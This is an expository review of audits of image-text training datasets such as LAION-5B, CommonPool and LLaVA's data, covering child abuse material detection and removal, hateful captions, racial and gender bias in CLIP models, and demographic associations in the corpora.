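Neither kind of hash can find an image that no organisation has yet examined, so auditors need a classifier for new images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had previously relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers, all of them opaque. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier along with details of its evaluation. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers it free to approved organisations, which must be able to review the flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

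### The Stanford search of LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used all of these methods together to search LAION-5B for abuse images in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He described the work in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). It began around September 2023, when someone outside Stanford reported suspicious content in the corpus after failing to get anyone to act. PhotoDNA found no matches in that first sample. Thiel's team then sampled the parts of the corpus most likely to contain abuse images, judging by keywords and LAION's own NSFW scores, and found matches.

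The Stanford team sent web addresses to Microsoft's service, which fetched and checked the images, so the team never had to download them. By default, the service accepted only about five queries a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so the team had to choose carefully which ones to check.

The team started with the pictures that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the picture's web address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff are permitted to view such images. They confirmed the match, rejected it or recorded that they could not judge the person's age. The team then searched the corpus for images close to the matched ones in CLIP's embedding space, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. The team ran pictures that PhotoDNA did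 not match through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and C3P checked the highest-scoring ones. Finally, the team compared NCMEC's exact hashes with those stored in LAION's metadata.

The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. Some images appeared more than once. The images came from mainstream sites such as Reddit, Twitter and WordPress as well as from pornographic sites.

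The study establishes a minimum, and neither figure can serve as an estimate for the whole corpus. Thiel picked the 32 million entries, about half a percent of LAION-5B, because they were the most suspicious, so scaling up from them would give a total that is far too high. Dividing 1,008 by 5.85 billion gives a rate that is too low, because nobody checked most of the corpus.

About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so models trained earlier may have learned from pictures he could no longer examine. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones, the original number would have been about 1.4 times what he found. The true factor is probably higher, because websites and hotlines work to take this material down. Thiel's guess, which he described to Hendrix as a "gut feeling", was two to five times.

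LAION had tried to keep such images out by using a machine-learning model to compare each picture with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel thought some of the terms were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal concept that such a model has barely learned, and people who post abuse images do not label them that way. He argued that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the corpus if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk in its public chat as early as 2021.

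### What Re-LAION-5B removed

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had heard of the findings from the press that same day, and that an earlier warning would have let it act sooner.

Public datasets usually carry a record of changes, so an update that removed only the few thousand links to abuse images would have shown people where to find them. LAION deleted tens of millions of other links in the same update to hide the illegal ones among them.

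LAION (2024) did not have to open any links to check the images, because since early 2023 it had held hashes of the corpus's images, computed for research on tampering with training data. It compared these with 14 million hashes from C3P (1,129 matches), 2.2 million from the British hotline Internet Watch Foundation (18 matches) and 3,114 from Thiel (1,714 matches). Many links matched more than one list, so the total was 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that outside bodies had confirmed. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

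LAION released the resulting dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.53 billion pairs. It has two versions. For the first, LAION also deleted about 65 million pairs that had an NSFW score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in the text. For the second, it lowered the cut-off to 0.45 to remove most sexual content, and deleted 176 million pairs.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the suspected links in the original corpus, and says it refutes talk of "many thousands". The bound covers only exact copies of images that C3P, the British hotline and Thiel had on their lists by July 2024. LAION mentions no perceptual matching, so a resized copy would have been missed. Stanford had already counted 3,226 suspected instances, almost a thousand more than LAION's bound. Some of those were surely false alarms, but LAION gives no evidence that all the extra ones were. Thiel found most of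 the abuse images among the pictures with very high NSFW scores, so the deletions by NSFW score probably removed much of what the lists missed, but nobody has measured how much is left.

The update also doesn't change copies that people downloaded before December 2023. LAION has asked their owners to compare them with the new list and delete anything that isn't on it, but can't force them to. Nor does the update change models already trained on the old corpus. One of these is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the Stanford report called the most popular model for generating explicit images. Lloyd Richardson of C3P told O'Brien and Hadero that "we can't take that back" because so many people keep it on their own computers. Thiel estimated that thousands of other models derive from it. The number of abuse images these models learned from is unknown. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, told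 The Register that it trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that part contained any abuse images.

### What AI companies found in their own data

Companies that keep their training data private have since begun to scan it for matches. In 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sexual abuse images in data it had gathered for AI training, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC said it could not act on the reports because Amazon had not said where the images came from.

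All of Amazon's reports came from comparing training data with hashes of known images, and none concerned AI-generated pictures. However, NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon's reports counted under it. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that for half a year, journalists and legislators mistook these reports for evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

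Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 flagged items from the public web, and they confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports. It had set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. Because it scanned billions of items, it still wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in a thousand.

This was a reasonable choice for cleaning a corpus. Amazon says it removed every flagged item before training, and a million items out of billions is a small loss. But the flags could not be used to count abuse images until people had checked them, and unchecked reports take up the time of staff who look for victims. Amazon says it has since made its detection more precise, and NCMEC noted better reports from the company in early 2026.

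In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports, not counting Amazon's, of abuse material that companies said they had found in training data, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found suspected material, which they reported. Meta said it scans its data but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic also scans, and said it had not reported any such material from its training data. Outsiders don't know how many pictures each company scanned, so they can't turn these counts into rates or rank the companies. But Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items exceed the 2,236 links that LAION removed, so the problem is not confined to open datasets. Thorn names NudeNet as another open dataset, besides LAION-5B, that contained abuse images.

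### Explicit material in CommonPool and LLaVA

Hong and colleagues looked for explicit material that CommonPool's NSFW filters had missed. Their audit stopped at the text, and they chose not to open the images with the most worrying captions. Auditors often limit themselves to text in this way, for legal reasons and for their own safety.

The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 websites from CommonPool and looked up their categories in a database run by Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. The sites it could classify accounted for about 400,000 image-text pairs. Of these, 4,104 came from sites in its NSFW category, which covers pornography and nudity but also extremism and violence. The researchers read the texts of these pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Five of those contained words that suggested a minor.

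Scaling these results up to the full corpus gives about 130 million pairs from NSFW sites and between 6.3 and 7.2 million with explicit text. Hong and colleagues present this range as a 95% confidence interval, but it is too narrow. The usual formula for 211 cases in a random sample of 400,000 gives 5.8 to 7.7 million. The uncertainty is even larger because the researchers sampled whole websites, and pairs from one site tend to be alike. The true total is also probably higher, because they read only English texts from sites that Cloudflare had classified as NSFW.

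CLIP filtering then removed most of the explicit texts, although it was not designed to do so. It kept 30% of all pairs and 25% of those from NSFW sites, but only 11 of the 211 pairs with explicit text (5%). This may be because such texts are often strings of search keywords that describe their pictures badly. The researchers estimate that the filtered corpus would still contain 250,000 to 450,000 explicit texts and about 33 million pairs from NSFW sites. Most of those pairs have harmless texts, and the content of their pictures is unknown. Hong and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume CommonPool is free of abuse images, because some abuse images in LAION-5B had also passed an NSFW classifier.

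*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller and more recent audit that covered both pictures and captions. It examined the 558,000 pairs used in the first training stage of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The researchers ran every picture through LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and disasters, and it flagged 7,600. They then passed LlavaGuard's written reasons to a language model, Command R+, which confirmed 7,111 of the flags. Toxic-BERT, a classifier trained on abusive online comments, flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence. The two checks together identified 7,531 distinct pairs, or 1.3% of the set, and the researchers deleted them all.

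The three counts imply that 472 pairs had both a flagged picture and a flagged caption, so an auditor who read only the captions would have missed 93% of the flagged pictures. This matters for the larger corpora, where cost and the law lead auditors to rely more on the text. For the same reason, the figure of 6 to 7 million explicit texts in CommonPool is a poor guide to the number of explicit pictures there.

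The 1.3% is hard to interpret. LlavaGuard's categories are broad enough that a news photograph of a flood could fall into one of them, although its rules make exceptions for educational and informational pictures. Command R+ judged the flags using LlavaGuard's descriptions, so if LlavaGuard misread a picture, Command R+ could easily repeat the mistake. Kanjula and colleagues left a check by human reviewers to future work. They also did not train a model on the reduced set, so they don't know whether deleting the 7,531 pairs makes LLaVA safer.

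## Hateful captions and the effect of dataset size

A caption can do harm even when its image is harmless. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) measured how many alt-text captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en were hateful, and examined whether the larger dataset had a higher share of them. A higher share would count against the common argument that a large enough dataset makes up for its bad entries.

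### The Hate Content Rate

The researchers scored each caption with pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier built to detect misogyny and racism. It gives a caption three scores between 0 and 1: "hateful" for hate speech, "targeted" for text aimed at specific people and not at a group in general, and "aggressive" for aggression or violence. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold. For $N$ captions, a type of speech $t$ and a threshold $P$, it is

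$$\psi_t(P)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(p_{t,i}>P\right)$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the score of caption $i$ for type $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For their main result, the researchers used a combined rate, which counts a caption if any of its three scores is above the threshold.

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, gives a mild example, a caption that begs anyone who knows a certain man to "tell him to BURN these pants!!" The caption scored 0.401 for hateful, 0.262 for targeted and 0.517 for aggressive. At a threshold of 0.5, it therefore adds to the aggressive and combined rates but not the hateful rate. At 0.6, it would not add to any of them.

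### LAION-400M against LAION-2B-en

The researchers compared their samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (95% confidence interval 0.341% to 0.347%). The larger corpus also had the higher rate at every other threshold and for each of the three scores.

Birhane and colleagues summarise this as a rise of about 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the lower bound for LAION-2B-en with the upper bound for LAION-400M (0.304%). The central estimates give a rise of 15%, with a range of roughly 13% to 18% from sampling error.

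They give 0.298% and 0.344% both as the combined rates and as the average rates for the hateful score alone. Both labels can be right only if almost no captions were like the one about the pants, which passed the threshold on its targeted or aggressive score but not on its hateful score. One label is probably wrong, though this doesn't affect which corpus had the higher rate.

At these rates, the full LAION-400M dataset would contain about 1.2 million flagged captions and LAION-2B-en about 8.0 million. (The researchers put the upper end for LAION-2B-en at 8.6 million, but 0.347% of 2.32 billion is 8.1 million.) Most of the increase comes from having more captions. At LAION-400M's rate, LAION-2B-en would have 6.9 million flagged captions, so the higher rate accounts for only about 1.1 million. For someone training a model, the rate matters more than the total. In a random sample of 100,000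 pairs from each dataset, about 344 from LAION-2B-en would have a flagged caption, compared with 298 from LAION-400M.

### Hateful captions beside pictures marked safe

LAION's NSFW classifier scores only the image. To find out whether it also catches hateful text, Birhane and colleagues compared its scores for LAION-2B-en with pysentimiento's scores for the captions. The correlation was 0.227 for hateful text, 0.215 for targeted text and 0.076 for aggressive text. A correlation of 0.227 means the image score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the hateful score.

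Hateful captions are much more common beside explicit pictures. About 6.3% of captions had a hateful score above 0.5 where the NSFW score was 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.24% where it was lower. But LAION's classifier marks the great majority of pictures as safe, so most of the hateful captions are beside those pictures. Deleting every picture with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more would lower the hateful rate from 0.344% to 0.24%, a drop of about 30%. In a corpus of this size, that would still leave more than 5 million hateful captions, though the researchers call the remainder "trace amounts".

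Among the pairs marked safe, Birhane and colleagues found inoffensive pictures whose captions described sexual violence against women. These pairs may be particularly harmful as training data for CLIP, because the model learns from them to connect abusive words with an ordinary picture of a woman. Kanjula and colleagues found the reverse mismatch in LLaVA's data, where most of the flagged pictures had captions that were not flagged. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both text and image. They also want dataset creators to publish the raw scores instead of a single "safe" label, because someone training a model to illustrate children's stories needs a stricter cut-off than someone generating stock photographs.

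### Does a larger corpus bring more hate?

The samples are large enough to show that pysentimiento flags a higher share of captions in LAION-2B-en, but not that dataset size is the reason. The researchers also ran a statistical test across the 160 files that make up the two corpora and found overwhelming evidence of a difference. But LAION had apparently shuffled the captions before splitting them into files, so the test only rules out chance in the sampling. The study still compares just two corpora, which differ in more than size.

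LAION used a looser CLIP threshold for the larger corpus, which Birhane and colleagues name as a possible cause of the gap. Their published comparison includes pairs of all scores. An auditor could test this explanation by recomputing the rate using only LAION-2B-en pairs that score at least 0.3, the cut-off for LAION-400M. If the gap disappeared, the looser filter would explain it.

Another weakness is that Birhane and colleagues did not check the classifier's output against hand-labelled alt-texts, and they know of no research on how it handles different topics or varieties of English. One of their examples, a partisan headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs, scored 0.902 for hateful, close to the scores of violent pornographic captions. The headline is a different kind of text from a slur or a description of rape,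 though some readers would call it hostile to immigrants. The researchers also cite earlier work that found hate-speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets written in African-American English as abusive. If pysentimiento has the same flaw, some of the flagged captions may be harmless text by Black writers.

If pysentimiento wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless captions, those errors would make up a third of the flags in LAION-400M. If the error rate was the same in both corpora, the true rise would be about 23% rather than 15%. But if the rate was 0.05 percentage points higher in LAION-2B-en, perhaps because it has more political headlines, errors could account for the whole difference.

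### Do models trained on the larger corpus behave worse?

The open-source project OpenCLIP has published CLIP models that share an architecture but were trained on different LAION datasets. In *On Hate Scaling Laws*, Birhane and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-L/14, a large CLIP architecture with 428 million parameters, on the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model picked the best of eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the other seven replaced "human being" with animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. These seven labels came from OpenAI's test of CLIP.

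| Training corpus | All portraits: "human being" | Black men: "criminal" | Black women: "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebImageText | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The LAION-2B-en model was also slightly more accurate than the LAION-400M model on ImageNet, so a developer who looked only at the standard test would have seen an improvement.

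In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models, including smaller ones, and found that the effect of the larger dataset differed by model size. For ViT-L/14, training on LAION-2B-en instead of LAION-400M raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered that probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, since the earlier test found a rise from 14% to 77.4% for Black men with ViT-L/14.

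The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was a senior adviser, said in its headline announcing the study that a larger training dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. That is true of ViT-L/14 but not of the smaller models. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the smaller corpus, classified nearly all the Black men as criminals, which was one of the worst results.

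The increase for large models also rests on less evidence than the total of 14 models suggests, because it comes from one architecture trained once on each corpus. Only three of the architectures had versions trained on both corpora, and several of the models are snapshots of one training run taken an epoch apart. The large architecture's two training runs also differed in length, with about 13 billion examples for the LAION-400M model (32 passes through its corpus) and about 32 billion for the LAION-2B-en model. Batch sizes may have differed too, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge.

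The list of captions is also a problem, because people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being" and the list had no ordinary alternative such as "man" or "woman". If a model scores "human being" low because it is an unusual description, the best match will be one of seven insults. The researchers acknowledge that changing the labels, the wording or the architecture could easily reverse the results, but they argue that they made the most standard choices available and still found serious harm.

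At both corpus sizes, however, the models labelled Black and Latino faces as criminal more often than White and Asian faces. With the small ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, the rates were 66% for Black faces, 52% for Latino, 37% for White and 24% for Asian. The shared list of captions can explain why all the rates are so high, but not why they differ between groups. Scores for the four animal labels were close to zero in every model. Similarly, when Gadre and colleagues tested their best DataComp models on another set of faces, the models classified at most 0.1% of any subgroup as non-human.

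Models that associate Black faces with crime could also affect later corpora, because developers use CLIP models to select training pairs. Birhane and colleagues show four portraits of Black people whose match with "a photo of a criminal" rose above 0.28 when they switched from the LAION-400M model to the LAION-2B-en model. A filter with a threshold of 0.28 would therefore keep such a pair only if it used the newer model. But a developer would probably choose a new threshold for each model, and we can't tell from four chosen portraits how often this would happen.

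### A second audit of the same corpora

In *Data Matters Most* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver compared small and large CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. They used about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, which is balanced by race and gender, and 4,934 pictures from PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and sports grounds. For each picture, they recorded whether the model preferred a crime-related label, a negative word about warmth towards others ("communion") or a negative word about competence and drive ("agency").

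Their main measure, Max Skew, compares how often two groups receive a label. If $p_{\text{high}}$ is the higher of the two rates and $p_{\text{low}}$ the lower, it comes to

$$S=\frac{p_{\text{high}}-p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{low}}}$$

If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the skew is 0.5, meaning Black men receive the label 50% more often. For race, the researchers average the skew over all pairs of groups. The measure becomes unstable when a label is rare. Rates of 5% and 1% also differ by four percentage points, but their skew is 4.

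Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias got worse when the corpus grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, but their results table does not support this. The table has six skew scores for each combination of two model sizes and two picture sets, which allows 24 comparisons between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The skew rose in 14 and fell in 10, which is not far from what chance would give. The share of pictures with a crime label stayed the same in one of the four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the other three.

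The results agree with *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* on one point. For the large model, the racial skew in crime labels rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on PATA. But the large LAION-2B-en model gave a crime label to only 3% of the FairFace portraits, whereas a model with the same architecture and training corpus labelled 77.4% of the Black men in the Chicago portraits "criminal". The different photographs may explain some of this difference, but the choice of labels probably explains more. Crime and non-human labels together covered at most 13% of the pictures in any FairFace test, so the models must have had other labels to choose from. Such a large difference makes it hard to say how often either model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use.

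### Studies that find no effect, or the opposite

A cleaner test of dataset size would change only the number of pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came close to this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs from the web, drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion, and trained models of three sizes on each corpus. Every model trained on up to 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller corpora were repeated more often. Corpus size had no effect on representation bias for gender or on association bias between gender and occupation.

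This is expected because a random tenth of a corpus links women with nursing about as often as the whole does. The study therefore conflicts with the claim that size itself amplifies bias, but not with the finding that LAION-2B-en differs from LAION-400M. The study is limited as evidence about hate because Google had removed images that its safety filter flagged as harmful, the smallest subset was more than twice the size of LAION-400M, and the bias tests covered gender and occupation, not crime labels.

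More data did help with rare subjects. Differences in accuracy between regions and income levels shrank. When the corpus grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, one model's accuracy at guessing where photographs of household objects came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A developer who kept only a small corpus to limit harmful captions could lose some of these gains.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, also found an advantage for larger corpora. They tested 194 public models on pictures with misleading clues. One task was to recognise blond hair on men, although most blond people in the data are women. Another was to identify a type of car against an unusual background and beside an unusual object. Models with more training data tended to do better on the group they handled worst, with rank correlations of 0.57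 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Larger corpora often have other advantages, such as better filtering, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size. The tasks also measured recognition accuracy, not whether models apply harmful labels such as "criminal" to people.

Other harms may grow with the size of the dataset. People form impressions of strangers from their faces, such as whether they look trustworthy. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely its pattern of impressions resembled that of people. A model may need many examples to learn such a subtle prejudice, unlike a crude stereotype, which is already present in a small sample.

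A corpus's contents probably matter more than its size. Al Sahili and colleagues compared large models trained on 400 million image-text pairs each and found that the gender skew in crime labels on FairFace was 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION's. Making the LAION corpus five times larger raised the skew only to 2.65. The small models reversed the order on the same portraits, with skews of 1.19 for OpenAI's data and 0.45 for LAION-400M, so neither source is consistently fairer. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, likewise found across 131 CLIP models that the choice of training corpus predicted bias better than the architecture did.

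## Who appears in the images and which words accompany them

If a corpus's contents matter more than its size, auditors need to know who appears in the images and which words describe them in the captions. Girrbach and colleagues measured both for nearly all of LAION-400M, using gender and race classifiers they had trained. Smaller audits cover other corpora, as well as groups that those classifiers can't label.

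### The people in LAION-400M

About 42% of the 199.9 million person boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest show people of both genders or have no clear gender cue. The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes. Excluding those boxes, the White share is at least 56% and the Black share about 14%. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each make up a small fraction.

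Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, so a model has many chances to associate a whole caption with one gender. Alt-text is attached to the whole picture, not to one person in it. If a caption contains the word "surgeon" and the picture shows a man and a woman, CLIP has little basis for associating the word with either gender. If the picture shows only a man, training links every word in the caption to men, including words about the room, a product for sale or a news story.

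The researchers also ran their classifiers on CC12M, a Google corpus of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. The shares were similar, with somewhat more White people and more pictures of men and women together.

### Crime words and sentiment

Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-texts for 63 words related to crime, such as "thug", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest". They left out pictures with mixed or unclear groups, then compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its usual share of the corpus. If $p_g$ is the usual share of group $g$ and $q_g$ its share of the pictures with a crime word, the relative change is

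$$\Delta_g=\frac{q_g-p_g}{p_g}$$

For example, if men make up 50% of all the pictures and 78.5% of those with a crime word, the relative change is $(78.5-50)/50=0.57$, or +57%. The researchers found this change for men, whose share of all the pictures is a little over half.

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
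| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on group size. A group that makes up half of the pictures can at most double its share, while a group at 3% could increase its share more than thirtyfold. The rate at which each group's captions contain a crime word is easier to compare. The ratio $q_g/p_g$ equals that rate divided by the average rate, so dividing one group's ratio by another's shows how many times higher its rate is. Captions of people perceived as Middle Eastern contain a crime word about 3.9 times as often as captions of White people ($3.06/0.78$), and captions of Black people contain one 1.9 times as often. With the round numbers in the example above, captions of men would contain one about 3.7 times as often as captions of women.

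Of the 59 crime words that appear in at least 100 captions, all but "felony" lean male, so the result for men does not depend on one or two common words.

A matching word does not show that the caption accuses anyone. The researchers dropped "insane" from an earlier list because it does not clearly refer to crime, yet they kept "battery", "warrant" and "conviction", which also have innocent meanings. The person in the picture may be a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime film. CLIP can learn to connect the word with similar-looking people in all of these cases, so the counts are good evidence of a risk to the model but weaker evidence that the captions themselves demean people. Someone would have to read a sample of the captions to find out whether they do.

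Girrbach and colleagues measured the captions' sentiment with VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words. Among captions with a nonzero score, 33% of men's and 21% of women's were negative. People perceived as Middle Eastern had the highest share of negative captions (40%) and the lowest average score (0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people).

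Captions of women are more positive on average than captions of men, but they are also more often abusive. The researchers ran pysentimiento, the classifier from the earlier audit of hateful captions, and found that hateful, targeted and aggressive text was all more common beside women. Many of the captions with high hate scores were pornographic. VADER may score some of these as positive, because a word like "beautiful" raises the score whatever the rest of the caption says. Pysentimiento's training data concerned hate against women and immigrants, so it may miss hostility towards men. An auditor who used only one of these tools would get a misleading answer about which gender fares worse in the corpus.

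### Topics linked to gender and race together

A list of crime words can only reveal associations that someone thought to look for. To find others, Girrbach and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a group $i$ and a topic $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

Suppose 4% of descriptions are of Black men and 1% are about basketball. If the two were unrelated, 0.04% of descriptions would be about Black men and basketball, and the PMI would be zero. If the actual figure is 0.12%, three times as high, the PMI is $\log 3\approx1.1$.

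This analysis used the descriptions that InternVL3 had written of each person, not the alt-texts. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a text's numerical representation into a few recurring features. They matched each feature to the closest names in a list of 2,392 topics and counted how often it occurred for each of 14 groups (two genders and seven race labels). These are some of the topics with the highest PMI, as the researchers condensed them:

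| Perceived race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | anime, video games, martial arts | anime, Chinese culture, schools and languages |
| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
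| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, sepak takraw, labour | sepak takraw, fruit and vegetables, markets |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Some of these topics are probably matching errors. The researchers discarded "Java (programming language)" for Southeast Asians because it stood for the island. For Black women, the full list ranks the sport of curling second and also includes the hoop and the rings, which are gymnastics equipment. These topics more likely reflect curly hair and hoop earrings, in which case "gymnastics" in the table has little to do with sport. PMI also does not account for how common a topic is, so a topic can top a group's list and still apply to few of its pictures.

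Girrbach and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which associations were harmful. They expected regional topics such as kabaddi, a South Asian team sport, and sepak takraw, a Southeast Asian ball game, partly because they had used country names to find training pictures for the race classifier. They were more concerned that Middle Eastern people were associated with weapons and the military, which portrays the region as a war zone, and Southeast Asians with markets and food, which makes that region look underdeveloped. They also noticed that White people are associated with generic topics such as health and pregnancy, as if they were the default. No religion is among the top 20 topics for White men or women, while Islam is the top topic for Middle Eastern people of both genders.

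One way to separate harmful associations from harmless ones is to ask, as Katzman and colleagues do, whether they help keep a group subordinate. By that test, the association with sepak takraw is harmless, but the link between Black women and poverty is not. The link between Middle Eastern people and Islam is harder to judge. A picture of someone praying demeans nobody, but if most training images of Middle Eastern people show them praying or carrying weapons, a model has few other examples of them to learn from.

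Members of a group may also disagree with researchers about what counts as harmful. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical system that removes sexually explicit images from social media. They thought defining the problem was the most consequential stage, and they objected that such classifiers flag queer bodies regardless of context. Four people can't speak for a community, but the LAION-400M topic audit involved even less consultation.

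The audit published with *MONET* used Qwen3-VL to label about 5 million images from that corpus, including whether each one was a stereotypical depiction. The model rarely labelled an image as stereotypical. This is weak evidence that the corpus is free of stereotypes, because most of them can't be seen in a single picture. A photograph of a Black basketball player is unremarkable, and the stereotype only appears when a large share of the pictures of Black men show basketball.

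### Other groups and other corpora

For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used people instead of classifiers. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 35,347 people in a sample from Google's Conceptual Captions, a corpus of 3.3 million image-text pairs from the web. They labelled 63.6% of these people as men and 35.1% as women, and 62.5% as White. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times. Women were posing in 42.8% of cases and men in 21%, while women were playing sports in 5.1% and men in 26.9%. The White share is close to LAION-400M's when boxes without a race label are excluded.

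Garcia and colleagues compared gaps in percentage points and concluded that Conceptual Captions, a web corpus, is less balanced than MSCOCO, an older collection that people annotated by hand. The gap between men and women was 28.5 points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in MSCOCO, and the gap between lighter and darker skin was 64 points in Conceptual Captions and 52.9 in MSCOCO. But nearly a third of the people in MSCOCO had no clear label, which makes its gaps smaller. MSCOCO is less balanced when measured by ratios. It has 2.0 men for every woman, compared with 1.8 in Conceptual Captions, and 7.5 people with lighter skin for every person with darker skin, compared with 5.1. These figures therefore don't show that web crawling made the balance worse.

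In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied which regions appear in captions that mention one of 20 everyday things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress. They used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to and a classifier to check that the thing was visible in the picture. More than half of the captions gave no location. In three English-language corpora, 48% of the captions with a location referred to the United States, Britain or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America.

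Caption language explains part of the geographic imbalance. South America's share rose to 26.4% in the Spanish captions of Re-LAION, and Japan ranked first in the Japanese captions. But adding languages mainly increases the representation of countries where people speak them. LAION-5B has 2.26 billion pairs in languages other than English, and Schuhmann and colleagues list Russian, French, German, Spanish and Chinese as the most common.

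A country can also appear often and still be shown in only a few ways. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION's English captions, but its pictures are less varied. The captions that mention Norway are mostly about mountains, views and bridges. Those that mention Mexico cover more subjects, including police and migrants, so more variety does not necessarily mean a kinder portrayal.

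In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) examined words for queer identities in LAION-400M. A topic classifier linked many of these words to sexual subjects. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". The researchers warn that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. They present the audit as a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers. The audit covers only captions that name an identity, so it may have missed many ordinary pictures of queer people.

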